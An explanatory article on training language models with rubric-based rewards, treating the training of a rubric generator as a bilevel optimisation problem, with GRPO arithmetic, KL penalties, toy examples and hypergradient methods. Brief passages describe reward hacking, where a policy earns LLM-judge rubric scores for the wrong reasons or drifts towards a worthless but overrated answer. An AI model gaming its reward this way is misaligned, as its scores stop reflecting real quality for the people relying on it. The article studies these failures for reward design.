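# Training a rubric generator and a policy as a two-level optimisation problem

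## Rubrics as rewards for language models

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains a language model on tasks that have no answer key. For each prompt, a person or another model writes a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. A judge model scores the trained model's answers against the rubric, and the score serves as the reward. In some systems, mostly from 2026, developers also train the language model that writes the rubrics, hoping that better rubrics will lead to better answers.

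In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt. An external scorer gives the answer a number, the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes well-rewarded answers more probable and badly rewarded ones less so. Over thousands of prompts, the policy moves towards whatever earns reward. Developers can convey what they want to the model only through the reward, so it matters a great deal where the reward comes from.

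For mathematics and code, the reward comes from a check. A program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests. *The Rules of the Game* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out in its survey of the field that no such check exists for a research report, which has to cover the question, draw on reliable sources and keep its facts straight over many pages. Medical advice is also hard to check, because two good replies may have almost no sentences in common, and a reply can get the diagnosis right but omit an important warning. Developers can instead train a reward model on pairs of answers that people have ranked, but it gives a single score without explaining it. Or they can ask a strong language model to rate each answer from 1 to 10, but this leaves the standard unstated, whereas a rubric puts it in writing.

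### From criteria to a score

A rubric is a list of written criteria for scoring an answer to a given prompt. Each criterion describes something that an answer either does or does not do, and has a numerical weight for how much it counts. A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight. The judge is the language model that checks the answer against each criterion, one at a time, and the rubric generator is the model that writes the rubric.

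Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, one of the systems that train the generator, turn the judge's verdicts into a score like this:

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

The denominator is the number of points a perfect answer would earn, so a perfect answer scores 1. An answer scores below 0 if it loses more points for faults than it earns.

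An example from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows the arithmetic. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) and a base deficit of 40 mEq/L should receive in the first four hours. The calculation in the reference answer is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, but the recommended initial dose is only about 150 mEq because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. Here are four of the rubric's seven criteria, paraphrased, with their published weights, applied to two invented answers. Answer A includes the 780 mEq calculation and recommends the full amount. Answer B includes the same calculation and recommends 150 mEq, but gives no reason.

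| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the bicarbonate requirement | 5 | met | met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | not met | met |
| Explains why only a partial correction comes first | 4 | not met | not met |
| Gives the full amount and does not mention the risk of overcorrection | −1 | met | not met |
| **Score** | | (5 − 1) / 14 = 0.29 | (5 + 5) / 14 = 0.71 |

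The ranking is right, but the weights are a little odd. Answer A could hurt the patient, but it loses only one point for that fault and still scores 0.29 for correct multiplication.

The reward depends on the judge as much as on the list of criteria. The published wording of the last criterion is looser than the paraphrase above, and a judge could reasonably apply it to answer B as well, since B mentions no risks either. B would then score 9/14, or 0.64, without any change to the answer. *MetaRubric* (2026) documents that judges also make plain mistakes, such as giving credit for content that the answer does not contain, and these mistakes go directly into the reward.

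Many rubric systems train or test on HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations, which uses the same kind of score. Physicians wrote its criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Papers describe the final step differently. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) lets a single conversation score below zero and clips only the overall mean to the range from 0 to 1, whereas *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) clips the score of every answer. If the score is used as a reward, clipping every answer means that the policy gets zero for any answer with a negative score, however bad it is.

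### How the scores change the policy

Most of these systems update the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares them with each other.

Suppose it writes four answers to the bicarbonate question: A and B from the table, a third (C) that meets all three positive criteria and commits no fault, and a fourth (D) that repeats A's mistake. The judge's verdicts give scores of 0.29, 0.71, 1.00 and 0.29. Subtract the group's mean, 0.57, from each, then divide by the group's standard deviation, 0.30. The result is the advantage of each answer:

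advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ (group standard deviation)

For A, B, C and D that comes to −0.94, 0.47, 1.41 and −0.94. The update makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) in B and C more likely, especially those in C, and the tokens in A and D less likely. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes the advantage as a multiplier on every token's share of the update. All the tokens in an answer get the same multiplier, so the update makes A's correct multiplication less likely along with its dangerous advice.

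PPO, the older method on which GRPO is based, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. GRPO saves memory and computation by using the group's average score instead. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, and Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16.

The drawback is that only differences within the group count. If all four answers score 0.71, the mean is also 0.71, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The same happens if all four scores are perfect or all are zero. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this advantage collapse.

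A single criterion can likewise have no effect in a group whose totals still vary. All four answers above apply the formula, and each earns 5 points for it. Removing that criterion lowers the totals from 4, 10, 14 and 4 to −1, 5, 9 and −1 but leaves their distances from the mean unchanged, so one of the two heaviest criteria in the list contributed nothing. *RuACT* (2026) describes the general case, in which a criterion cancels out, whatever its weight, if all the sampled answers pass it or all fail it.

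Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small differences in score. The first answer gets an advantage of −1.73 whether the group's scores are 0, 1, 1 and 1 or 0.98, 1, 1 and 1. When scores are nearly equal, a single verdict on a trivial criterion can therefore affect the policy update as much as a serious error in an answer would.

### The penalty for moving away

GRPO on its own will carry the policy wherever the score rises, including to answers so unusual that the judge's verdicts on them are worth little. The standard precaution is a penalty on distance from a reference model, usually a copy of the policy as it stood before this training. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the goal as follows:

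maximise: average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

An answer's log ratio is the natural logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log ratio over the policy's answers, and the coefficient β sets how heavily it is penalised. An answer that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference model has a log ratio of about 2.3. With β at 0.04, the penalty for that answer is about 0.09, so a shift of this size is worthwhile only if it raises the score by more than that.

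*DeepSeekMath* adds the KL penalty to the training loss instead of the reward, so the penalty does not affect the comparison of scores within a group. When all the scores in a group are equal, only the penalty changes the policy, moving it back towards its starting point.

*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) leaves the penalty out of its mathematics training to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it too. But both reward answers that a program can check for correctness. A rubric score from a language-model judge is easier to earn for the wrong reasons (reward hacking), so the case for keeping the penalty is stronger for rubric rewards. Ding and colleagues keep it for both the policy and the rubric generator.

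### Where rubrics come from

Experts can write rubrics, but this takes a lot of work. HealthBench has about 48,000 criteria from clinicians for 5,000 conversations. It takes less work to prompt a strong language model. The developer can show it the question and perhaps a good answer, or show it a better and a worse answer and ask what separates them. A developer can also train a rubric generator and reward it for writing useful rubrics.

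*Rubrics as Rewards* belongs to the prompted kind, and much of the later work builds on it. *RuACT* trains on its datasets, and Ding and colleagues test on one of them. For that paper, Gunjal and colleagues started with about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions that had reference answers. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini write a rubric for each question, asking for 7 to 20 criteria labelled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. They then kept the rubrics fixed while training Qwen2.5-7B by GRPO, with GPT-4o-mini as judge.

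They tried two ways of turning verdicts into reward. The first was a weighted sum much like the formula above. It divided by the sum of all the weights, but for training they worded the pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation"), so every weight was positive and the two formulas agree. In the second, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. The second did better overall. A policy trained with it scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions scored against an answer key, than a policy rewarded with a rating given without a rubric. Part of the HealthBench gain may be skill at satisfying one particular judge, because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation.

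A follow-up experiment separates the ingredients. The policies trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and faced 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Bare rating by the judge | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

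Using a rubric instead of a bare rating raised the score by eight points, and showing the generator a good answer added almost four more. Physicians' rubrics did no better than the model's, and the one-point gap between them is too small to mean much. In another comparison, without reference answers, rubrics from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, and rubrics from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters led to 31.9%. This is encouraging for training a generator, because a small model takes far less compute to train and already starts within a few points of a large one.

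### Why a fixed list wears out

The method's weakness is that the rubric stays fixed while the policy changes. Ding and colleagues expect that the criteria may be too strict for a weak policy early on, so all its answers score low. Later, nearly all answers satisfy the same criteria, and the scores bunch together at the top. The policy learns little from GRPO in either case. *DeepSeekMath* had already raised this concern about reward models in 2024, noting that an old one might not be good enough to supervise a policy that had since changed. It tried retraining the reward model on the policy's newer answers, with a tenth of the old data mixed in.

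Measurements support the late half of this account better than the early half. *RARE* (2026) tracks the share of initial criteria on which all eight sampled answers have received full credit at some point in training. This share rises faster later in training. However, it is cumulative and can never fall, so it also includes criteria that later became informative again.

*RuACT* reports a medical training run in which all the sampled answers failed the criterion in 25% of the prompt-and-criterion pairs and all of them passed it in 36%. These two groups together made up close to 60% of pairs at every checkpoint shown, and three in four prompts had criteria of both kinds at once. A rubric can evidently contain some criteria that are too hard for a policy and others that are too easy. Replacing an easy rubric with a harder one halfway through training would therefore miss much of the problem.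 Criteria have to be revised individually, for thousands of prompts, while the policy is still changing. Physicians cannot work that fast, but a language model can, provided that its developers can say what counts as a good revision.

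## The two-level problem and its purpose

One way to judge a rubric is by how good a policy is after training on it. By this standard, it does not matter whether the rubric reads sensibly or whether its scores agree with human labels of answers. Writing rubrics then becomes an optimisation problem that contains a second one, training the policy. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem.

Let φ stand for the generator's parameters. The two levels are:

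inner problem: π*(φ) = the policy that maximises [average score on φ's rubrics − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)]

outer problem: choose φ to maximise U(π*(φ))

The inner problem is ordinary rubric training. The generator stays fixed, and the policy trains until it can no longer raise its penalised score. The outer objective, U, measures the quality of that policy independently of the generator's rubrics. The generator therefore affects U only through the policy and is not rewarded for high rubric scores, which it could produce by writing criteria that every answer meets.

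### The policy that a rubric produces

With the KL penalty in place, the inner problem has an exact solution. The best policy gives each answer the probability

π*(answer) = reference probability × exp(score ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange the formula to give the score:

score = β × log(π* ÷ reference probability) + β × log Z

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024) give the solution in this form in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*. Substituting it for the score in the inner problem cancels the reference probabilities and leaves β × log Z − β × KL(policy ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero if the policy equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only maximum.

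In a toy case, a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, which start out equally likely and have true values of 1, 0.5 and 0. U is the average true value of the policy's answers, so it starts at 0.50. A and B meet criterion 1, while B and C meet criterion 2. The generator chooses only the weight w on criterion 1, and criterion 2 gets 1 − w. A therefore scores w, B scores 1 and C scores 1 − w.

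With β at 0.5, each answer's probability is proportional to exp(2 × score). If w is 1, these values are 7.39 for A, 7.39 for B and 1 for C, which normalise to probabilities of 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. U is then 0.468 × 1 + 0.468 × 0.5 = 0.70.

| | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average rubric score | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| After training, w = 0 | 0.06, 0.47, 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
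| After training, w = 0.5 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| After training, w = 1 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

The average rubric score rises from 0.67 to 0.94 at both w = 0 and w = 1, so a developer who watched only the training reward could not tell the two runs apart, even though one of them makes the policy much worse. At w = 0.5 the score also rises, but training moves probability away from the best and worst answers equally, and the policy ends no better than it began.

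U rises steadily with w. For example, increasing w from 0.5 to 0.6 raises U from 0.50 to 0.54. The hypergradient is this rate of change, including the effect of the policy's response to w. A generator that could follow it would arrive at w = 1.

Even there U is only 0.70, because neither criterion ranks A above B. A generator that writes text could also add a criterion that only A meets. If that criterion carries all the weight, U reaches 0.84. With a KL penalty of this size, that is better for training than a rubric that reproduces the true values exactly, with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, which gives 0.79. The penalty limits how far the policy can move, and half marks for B use up some of that movement on a mediocre answer. The advantage disappears as β shrinks, since both rubrics then lead to a policy that nearly always answers A.

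The penalty also keeps the outer problem well defined. Without it, B is the only top-scoring answer for any w strictly between 0 and 1, so the policy always answers B and U stays at 0.50 throughout that range. At w = 1, A and B tie, so any mix of the two is optimal and U could be anything from 0.50 to 1. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general condition that either the inner problem has a single best policy or all its best policies give the same value of the outer objective. *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues, 2024) meets this condition with a bonus for randomness, which amounts to a KL penalty towards a policy that picks at random. The bonus also makes the best policy change smoothly with the reward, so the outer problem has a gradient to follow.

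No one can compute π* for a real language model, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. Training only approximates π*, because it runs for a limited number of steps on a network whose parameters affect all prompts at once. In *PARL*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) assume a unique best policy and acknowledge that this restricts the kinds of policy their theory covers. For other kinds, they write, one can hope for an approximate local optimum at most. In practice, two training runs on the same rubrics can end in different policies, so U depends on the training recipe as well as the rubrics.

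### Where the problem comes from

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, framed the problem in terms of evolution. An animal learns from rewards such as the pleasure of eating, but natural selection acts on its fitness. They defined an optimal reward function as the one that gives a learning agent the highest expected fitness over a range of environments. Fitness here corresponds to U.

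In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, a simulated animal lives on a 6 × 6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Each time step without hunger adds one point of fitness. Water adds none, but the animal cannot eat while it is thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions and gave the animal 75,000 steps to learn under each. The best one penalised being hungry and thirsty (−0.05) more than being hungry but not thirsty (−0.01). Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also added a penalty for thirst. Other reward functions kept the animal free of thirst far more of the time, but it gained less fitness.

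The equivalent for rubrics would be a criterion that describes nothing valuable in itself but belongs in the rubric because it helps the policy learn. Its weight would also have to be about right, and no one could work out the right weight by reading the rubric.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that a reward different from the designer's own goal can help because the agent is limited. An agent that can plan only a few moves ahead, or that has a faulty model of its surroundings, may do better by the designer's measure if its reward compensates for that weakness. In the toy case, the limitation is the KL penalty. Sorg and colleagues also replaced exhaustive search with gradient steps on the designer's return, taken during a single agent's lifetime. A related paper by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, *Strong Mitigation*, describes the two-level structure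 in its subtitle, "Nesting Search for Good Policies Within Search for Good Reward".

Work on reward shaping brought the problem closer to rubrics. Shaping adds extra rewards to a task whose own reward is too rare to learn from. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, started from the observation that people often choose these extras badly, so that using them in full may not help. They trained the policy on

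task reward + weight × shaping reward

and learned a weight for each situation and action. The inner problem trains the policy on this sum. The outer problem adjusts the weights so that the resulting policy earns as much of the original task reward as possible. In their tests with simulated physics, the method made use of helpful shaping rewards and ignored unhelpful ones. Sometimes it even turned a harmful shaping reward to good account.

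This closely resembles the toy case, with the learned weights in place of w. But the policy in Hu and colleagues' system still trains partly on the true reward, which the simulator already supplies exactly. A policy that trains on rubrics usually receives only the rubric score, so if the generator gets its criteria wrong, nothing else in the reward corrects the policy.

Chakraborty and colleagues extended the bilevel form to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of the policy's outputs and a reward model learns to predict their choices. They believe they were the first to do so. The usual procedure trains the policy, collects comparisons of its outputs, refits the reward model and repeats. In their account, the refitting step treats the comparisons as fixed data, although changing the reward model would change the policy and therefore which outputs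 people compare. Their method includes this dependence and needed up to 63% fewer samples on simulated robot tasks. They did not test it on language models.

Their outer objective for RLHF differs somewhat from U because it measures how well the reward model predicts people's choices between the policy's outputs, rather than how good those outputs are. A poor policy could score well on it if its bad outputs were easy to tell from its very bad ones. The outer objective in reward shaping, the true reward of the resulting policy, is closer to what a rubric generator should achieve.

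Shen and colleagues treat RLHF, reward shaping and leader-follower games as cases of one problem. They also point out a shortcut for RLHF. The rearranged formula above expresses the score in terms of the policy's probabilities, and substituting it into the reward model's training loss removes the inner problem. The result is close to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The same substitution would not give a rubric generator, because a rubric's scores have to come from written criteria that a judge applies, and the policy's probabilities contain no criteria.

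### Anticipating the policy, or taking turns with it

"Bilevel" has a second meaning in recent work on rubrics. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes a system in which a generator writes rubrics after seeing a set of the policy's answers, and it calls the following a bilevel problem. For each round t:

upper level: choose the policy θ that scores best under the evaluator φ(t)

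lower level: φ(t) = the evaluator that does best on answers from the previous policy, θ(t−1)

The levels have swapped, so the policy is now the upper one. The subscript in θ(t−1) matters more, because it means that the previous policy is already fixed when the evaluator trains in round t. A developer can therefore finish the lower problem before starting the upper one, as the paper's training procedure does. The evaluator fits the answers that the policy has just given, and its objective does not depend on how the policy will respond to the new rubrics, so neither problem is nested inside the other.

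Economists distinguish the two arrangements by what the first mover takes into account. In a Stackelberg game, a leader chooses its move first, knowing that a follower will respond in its own best interest. Thoma and colleagues give the example of a government that sets tax rates, after which households decide how much to work and spend. A government that anticipates this response accounts for it when setting the rates. If the government instead takes turns with the households, it sets the rates that would have been best for last year's behaviour and sees only the following year how households changed what they do.

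A second toy case shows that the loss can be large. In this case, β is 0.04 and there are four possible answers, one of which, S, is rare and worthless. Rubric 1 gives S its top score. Rubric 2 scores S correctly but ranks the two good answers, P and Q, in the wrong order.

| Answer | Starting probability | True value | Score on rubric 1 | Score on rubric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 33% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
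| Q | 33% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 |
| R | 33% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 1% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | | 98% | 67% |
| **U after full training** | | | 0.18 | 0.91 |

The second-to-last row covers pairs of answers from the starting policy, excluding pairs with equal true values. Rubric 1 orders 98% of them correctly because S rarely appears. A generator that learns to rank the current policy's answers would therefore strongly prefer rubric 1. But a policy trained fully on rubric 1 gives answer S 82% of the time, and U falls from 0.63 to 0.18. Rubric 2 makes many more mistakes on the current policy's answers, but they do little harm because both of the answers it confuses are good. A leader that anticipated the policy's response would choose rubric 2.

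Updating the generator and the policy in turn offers some protection here. In the next round, most of the policy's answers are S, and a generator with reliable information about quality will detect the mistake. If the rounds are short, it may do so before much damage is done. Raising β to 0.5 imitates a short round on rubric 1. The probability of S rises from 1% to only about 2%, and U rises to 0.84 because the policy has moved mostly from R to P and Q. The previous policy is then a fair guide to the next one. How much foresight matters depends on how far the policy moves between generator updates.

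Short rounds do not help, however, if the generator is trained for the wrong objective. Training it more often to score the current answers well does not train it to produce a policy with a high U. Its criteria could be updated after every change in the policy and still gradually become worse measures of quality. The evaluator in *DynamicRubric* trains partly on answers that already have a ranking, which works against this, but no part of its reward measures the policy that its rubrics later produce.

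A method can update the policy and the weights in turn and still anticipate how the weights will affect the policy, as Hu and colleagues do. When they update the weights, they calculate how slightly different weights would have changed the last policy update, and how that change would have affected the true reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another arrangement, in which a second agent supplies extra rewards while the policy is learning. That agent does not formally solve an outer problem, but its training aims to raise the reward the policy earns from the environment. For any system labelled "bilevel", it is therefore worth checking whether the generator's own reward measures the policy that results from its rubrics or only how the rubrics perform on existing answers.

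### What can serve as the outer objective

In a simulated game, U is part of the game, but open-ended answers have no such built-in measure. If developers had one that was exact and fast, they could use it directly as the policy's reward and would not need rubrics. Any U for these tasks will therefore be slow, imperfect, or both. The two-level approach can still make sense because the rubrics score every answer in training, while U only has to assess a policy occasionally, so a measure that is far too slow to be the reward may still be usable as U.

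People's judgements of answers to held-out prompts, which neither the policy nor the generator trained on, are probably the closest to what developers want. But they are slow to collect, and they depend on who judges and how carefully. A reader without medical training may well prefer the fluent answer that recommends the full 780 mEq of bicarbonate. A physician would catch the error, but physicians' time is scarce. People also judge answers one or two at a time, so they are unlikely to notice that a policy has begun to give the same advice to everyone.

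Benchmarks are quicker, but those for open-ended writing mostly rely on a language model as judge, which may share the training judge's weaknesses. *DynamicRubric* tests its policies on four such benchmarks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge, and again with GPT-4.1. Agreement between the two makes it less likely that a result reflects one model's quirks, but both could still favour the same superficial features. The paper also includes mathematics and coding tests, where a program can check the answers. Scores on these tests are more trustworthy, but they measure skills that can be assessed without a rubric.

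*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* reports a live comparison in WeChat Search, the search service of the Chinese messaging app, that measured the total number of searches, the time users spent and a count of positive actions. Unlike benchmark scores, these measures come from real people using the service, but they are ambiguous. Extra searches could mean that people trust the service more or that the first answer did not help, and a long visit could mean interest or difficulty. The measures also don't show whether an answer that pleased a user was correct.

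That paper uses all these measures to evaluate the finished policy and none to train the generator. A measure used for training would lose some of its value as evidence, because a generator trained hard enough to raise U will also raise it in ways that have nothing to do with quality. Developers who train on U would need a separate measure, not used in the generator's training, to find out whether the policy has improved.

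Using U for training also requires a lot of computation, because each value of U takes a full run of policy training followed by an evaluation. Singh and colleagues could try all 3,240 of their reward functions because a lifetime on a 6 × 6 grid is quick to simulate. The rubric generator in *DynamicRubric* has eight billion parameters, and each trial of a new setting would mean training another language model by reinforcement learning, so finding a good generator by trial and error is infeasible.

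## Sending the policy's results back to the generator

Developers who don't have the resources to try generators one by one can instead improve the rubric in small steps. To do this, they need to know how U changes when the rubric changes slightly. This rate of change is called the hypergradient, and it has a short formula for a policy with a KL penalty.

### What makes a criterion useful

Take the first toy case, with weights of w and 1 − w on the two criteria and β at 0.5. Write s′ for the rate at which an answer's score changes as w rises. In the formula for the trained policy, exp(score ÷ β) grows at a relative rate of s′ ÷ β, but the probabilities still have to add up to 1, so an answer becomes more likely only if its score rises faster than the average:

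rate of change of probability = probability × (s′ − average s′) ÷ β

Multiplying each answer's rate by its true value and adding up the results gives the hypergradient:

dU/dw = (1/β) × Cov(true value, s′)

The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, taken over the trained policy's answers. At w = 0.5 it works out as follows:

| Answer | Probability | True value | s′ | Product of the three |
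|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.212 | 1 | 1 | 0.212 |
| B | 0.576 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.212 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The average of s′ is zero, so the covariance is 0.212, and dividing by 0.5 gives a hypergradient of about 0.42. Raising w by 0.1 should therefore raise U by about 0.04, which matches the rise from 0.50 to 0.54 found earlier.

If the score is a plain weighted sum, adding weight to a criterion raises the scores of only the answers that meet it. This improves the policy only if some of its answers meet the criterion and others do not, and if those that meet it are better on average. If every answer meets the criterion, its covariance with answer quality is zero and its weight makes no difference, just as it cancels out of a GRPO group. A criterion can also give different scores to different answers and still harm the policy. If half the answers meet it but they are the worse half, the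 covariance is negative, and the policy gets worse as the weight grows.

Most rubric scores are also divided by the total of the positive weights, so raising the weight on one positive criterion reduces the influence of the others. The increase helps only if that criterion's covariance with true value is higher than the whole score's.

The formula holds only for small changes, because it averages over the answers that the policy gives now. In the second toy case, rubric 1 gave its top score to a rare, worthless answer, S, and rubric 2 ranked the two good answers in the wrong order. A policy trained on rubric 2 almost never gives answer S. Suppose the developer blends in a share v of rubric 1. At v = 0 the hypergradient is slightly positive, about 0.05, because rubric 1 ranks the good answers correctly. Increasing v in small steps raises U from 0.91 to 0.99 at a v of about 0.7. Beyond that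 point S starts to appear, the covariance turns negative, and a generator that followed the gradient would stop. A single jump from v = 0 to v = 1 would lower U to 0.18, a drop that can't be predicted from the gradient at v = 0.

### Hypergradients for larger policies

The covariance formula assumes that training can change each answer's probability freely, but in a neural network the probabilities depend on shared parameters. Researchers have developed several general ways to calculate or approximate the hypergradient.

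Implicit differentiation starts from a fully trained policy, where the gradient of the inner objective is zero. If the reward changes slightly, the policy's parameters have to shift until that gradient is zero again:

shift in the policy = −(Hessian)⁻¹ × (mixed derivatives)

The Hessian contains the second derivatives of the inner objective for every pair of policy parameters. The mixed derivatives measure how a change in the reward alters the policy's gradient. Multiplying the resulting shift in the policy's parameters by the gradient of the outer objective U gives the hypergradient. For a policy with eight billion parameters, the Hessian would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Algorithms can avoid writing it out, but they still have to estimate the effect of its inverse from noisy samples.

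The method also needs the Hessian to be invertible, and most of the theory assumes that the inner problem is strongly convex, which gives it a single optimum. Shen and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning problems are not strongly convex, so the implicit gradient may not be defined. Chakraborty and colleagues used this method on simulated robots in *PARL*. In *SAIL*, Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) call the second-order calculation infeasible for models with billions of parameters and warn that approximations like the one in *PARL* can be arbitrarily bad. The warning carries some weight because the two papers share several authors.

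Unrolling uses a few policy updates instead of training the policy fully. The developer records every operation in those updates and differentiates U backwards through the record to the reward. In the simplest case, a single update multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η × score) and rescales, where η is the step size. The same algebra as before then gives a derivative of η × Cov(true value, s′). In the first toy case, with equal starting probabilities and w and η both at 0.5, the derivative is 0.15, which has the right sign but is only about a third of the full effect.

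Hu and colleagues differentiate through one update in this way. Longer records take more memory, because the calculation needs the intermediate versions of the network, but shorter ones miss slow damage, such as the spread of answer S in the second toy case, which has barely begun after a short round of training.

Penalty methods avoid second derivatives altogether. Shen and colleagues replace the two levels with one objective, which they optimise over the reward and the policy together:

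maximise: U(policy) − λ × (best achievable inner objective − this policy's inner objective)

The term in brackets is how far the policy falls short of the optimum for the current reward, so it is zero only if the policy is optimal. A large λ therefore keeps the policy close to what full training would produce.

To find the gradient for the reward, the method compares two policies. The plain policy is trained on the reward alone, and the nudged policy is trained on the reward plus a small bonus for U. The update raises the scores of answers that the nudged policy gives more often than the plain one and lowers the scores of those it gives less often. In the first toy case at w = 0.5, a bonus of 0.1 times the true value raises the probability of A from 21.2% to 23.4% and lowers that of C from 21.2% to 19.1%. The average of s′ is 0.042 for the nudged policy and zero for the plain one. Dividing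 the difference by 0.1 gives, without a Hessian, the same hypergradient as before, 0.42.

However, each update to the reward requires a nearly optimal plain policy, so the inner training has to run repeatedly. The reward also has to be differentiable, and if there is more than one best policy, they have to be interchangeable. Shen and colleagues tested the method on ten randomly generated leader-follower games, each with 100 states and five actions per player. The leader earned more than it did when both players simply improved their own returns. They also trained agents on three Atari games, using the game score to simulate human preferences. Compared with the usual RLHF procedure, the method gave better results on BeamRider and MsPacman, and similar results with steadier training on Seaquest.

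*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, from January 2026, removes the repeated inner training. Its algorithm updates the plain policy, the nudged policy and the reward at every iteration, with larger steps for the policies so that they can adjust as the reward changes. It also phases out a bonus for randomness, so it ends up solving the version of the problem that has no bonus.

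The paper proves that this converges, but slowly. After k iterations, the bound on the squared hypergradient is proportional to k^(−1/10), apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the bound takes about a thousand times as many iterations. If the bonus stays in place, the exponent is −1/3, and halving the bound takes eight times as many. Rubric training usually keeps its KL penalty, so it is closer to the faster case. However, the proof covers only policies that store a separate number for every state and action, and it assumes that the reward changes smoothly with its parameters.

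The paper includes two experiments. In the first, the outer level places a goal on a 10 × 10 grid and an agent learns to reach it. The problem is small enough to calculate the outer objective exactly, and the single-loop method outperformed a version that trained the policies almost to completion before each outer update. In the second, a four-layer transformer learns to write cheerful tweets, with another small transformer as the reward model and a rule-based sentiment program in place of human judges. Training the reward model and the policy in turn got stuck at a worse solution, as did ordinary RLHF. This result is the clearest evidence that anticipating the policy's response can help when the policy writes text, but the models were very small and the sentiment program supplied both the preferences and the final measure.

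A cruder baseline in that paper trains the policy twice, once with a slightly higher setting of the reward and once with a slightly lower one, and compares the results. This finite-difference method is inefficient, as the paper says, but it needs no derivative of the reward.

*SAIL* reached much larger models, with 0.5, 3.8 and 8 billion parameters, by removing the reward model and, as in DPO, replacing its scores with an expression based on the policy's probabilities. The resulting gradient is DPO's usual gradient plus terms for how a change in the policy alters the answers being compared and, in some versions, the preferences between them. In one version, the policy generates some of the training answers and also supplies the preferences between them. This version raised the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against the dataset's preferred answers from 39.1% under DPO to 50.4%. On the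 smallest model, it took 86% more training time than DPO. These gains are useful for preference training, but the method, like DPO, has no role for a rubric generator.

### Why rubrics are harder

The penalty and single-loop methods require the derivative of each answer's score with respect to the reward's parameters. A rubric generator's parameters set the probabilities of words. The generator samples a rubric from those probabilities, and a judge then applies it. A tiny change in the parameters changes the probability of each rubric, but it does not alter a rubric already sampled. Wording cannot vary continuously between, for example, "mentions the risk of overcorrection" and "explains why overcorrection is dangerous".

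Criterion weights are numbers, so they could have derivatives if a program adds up the verdicts. But Chen and colleagues, for example, have the judge give a single overall rating, as Gunjal and colleagues did in one version, so the judge reads the weights as text. Differentiating through the judge would require access to its parameters, which are not available for a judge behind a commercial interface, such as GPT-4o-mini.

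Another difficulty is that one network answers every prompt, so training on the bicarbonate question also changes what the policy writes about potassium or insulin. U depends entirely on such changes because it measures answers to held-out prompts. A rubric may improve or damage answers to hundreds of other questions, but the final value of U does not show which rubric was responsible.

The score-function estimator gets round the text and the judge. It treats the rubrics as an action and U as the reward for it:

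gradient for the generator = average of (U − baseline) × ∇ log(probability of the rubrics)

The developer samples rubrics from the generator, trains a policy on them and measures U. If U is above a baseline, such as the average over several runs, the update makes those rubrics more likely. This is the same principle GRPO uses to update the policy, with a whole training run in place of a single answer. The developer only has to differentiate the generator's probabilities.

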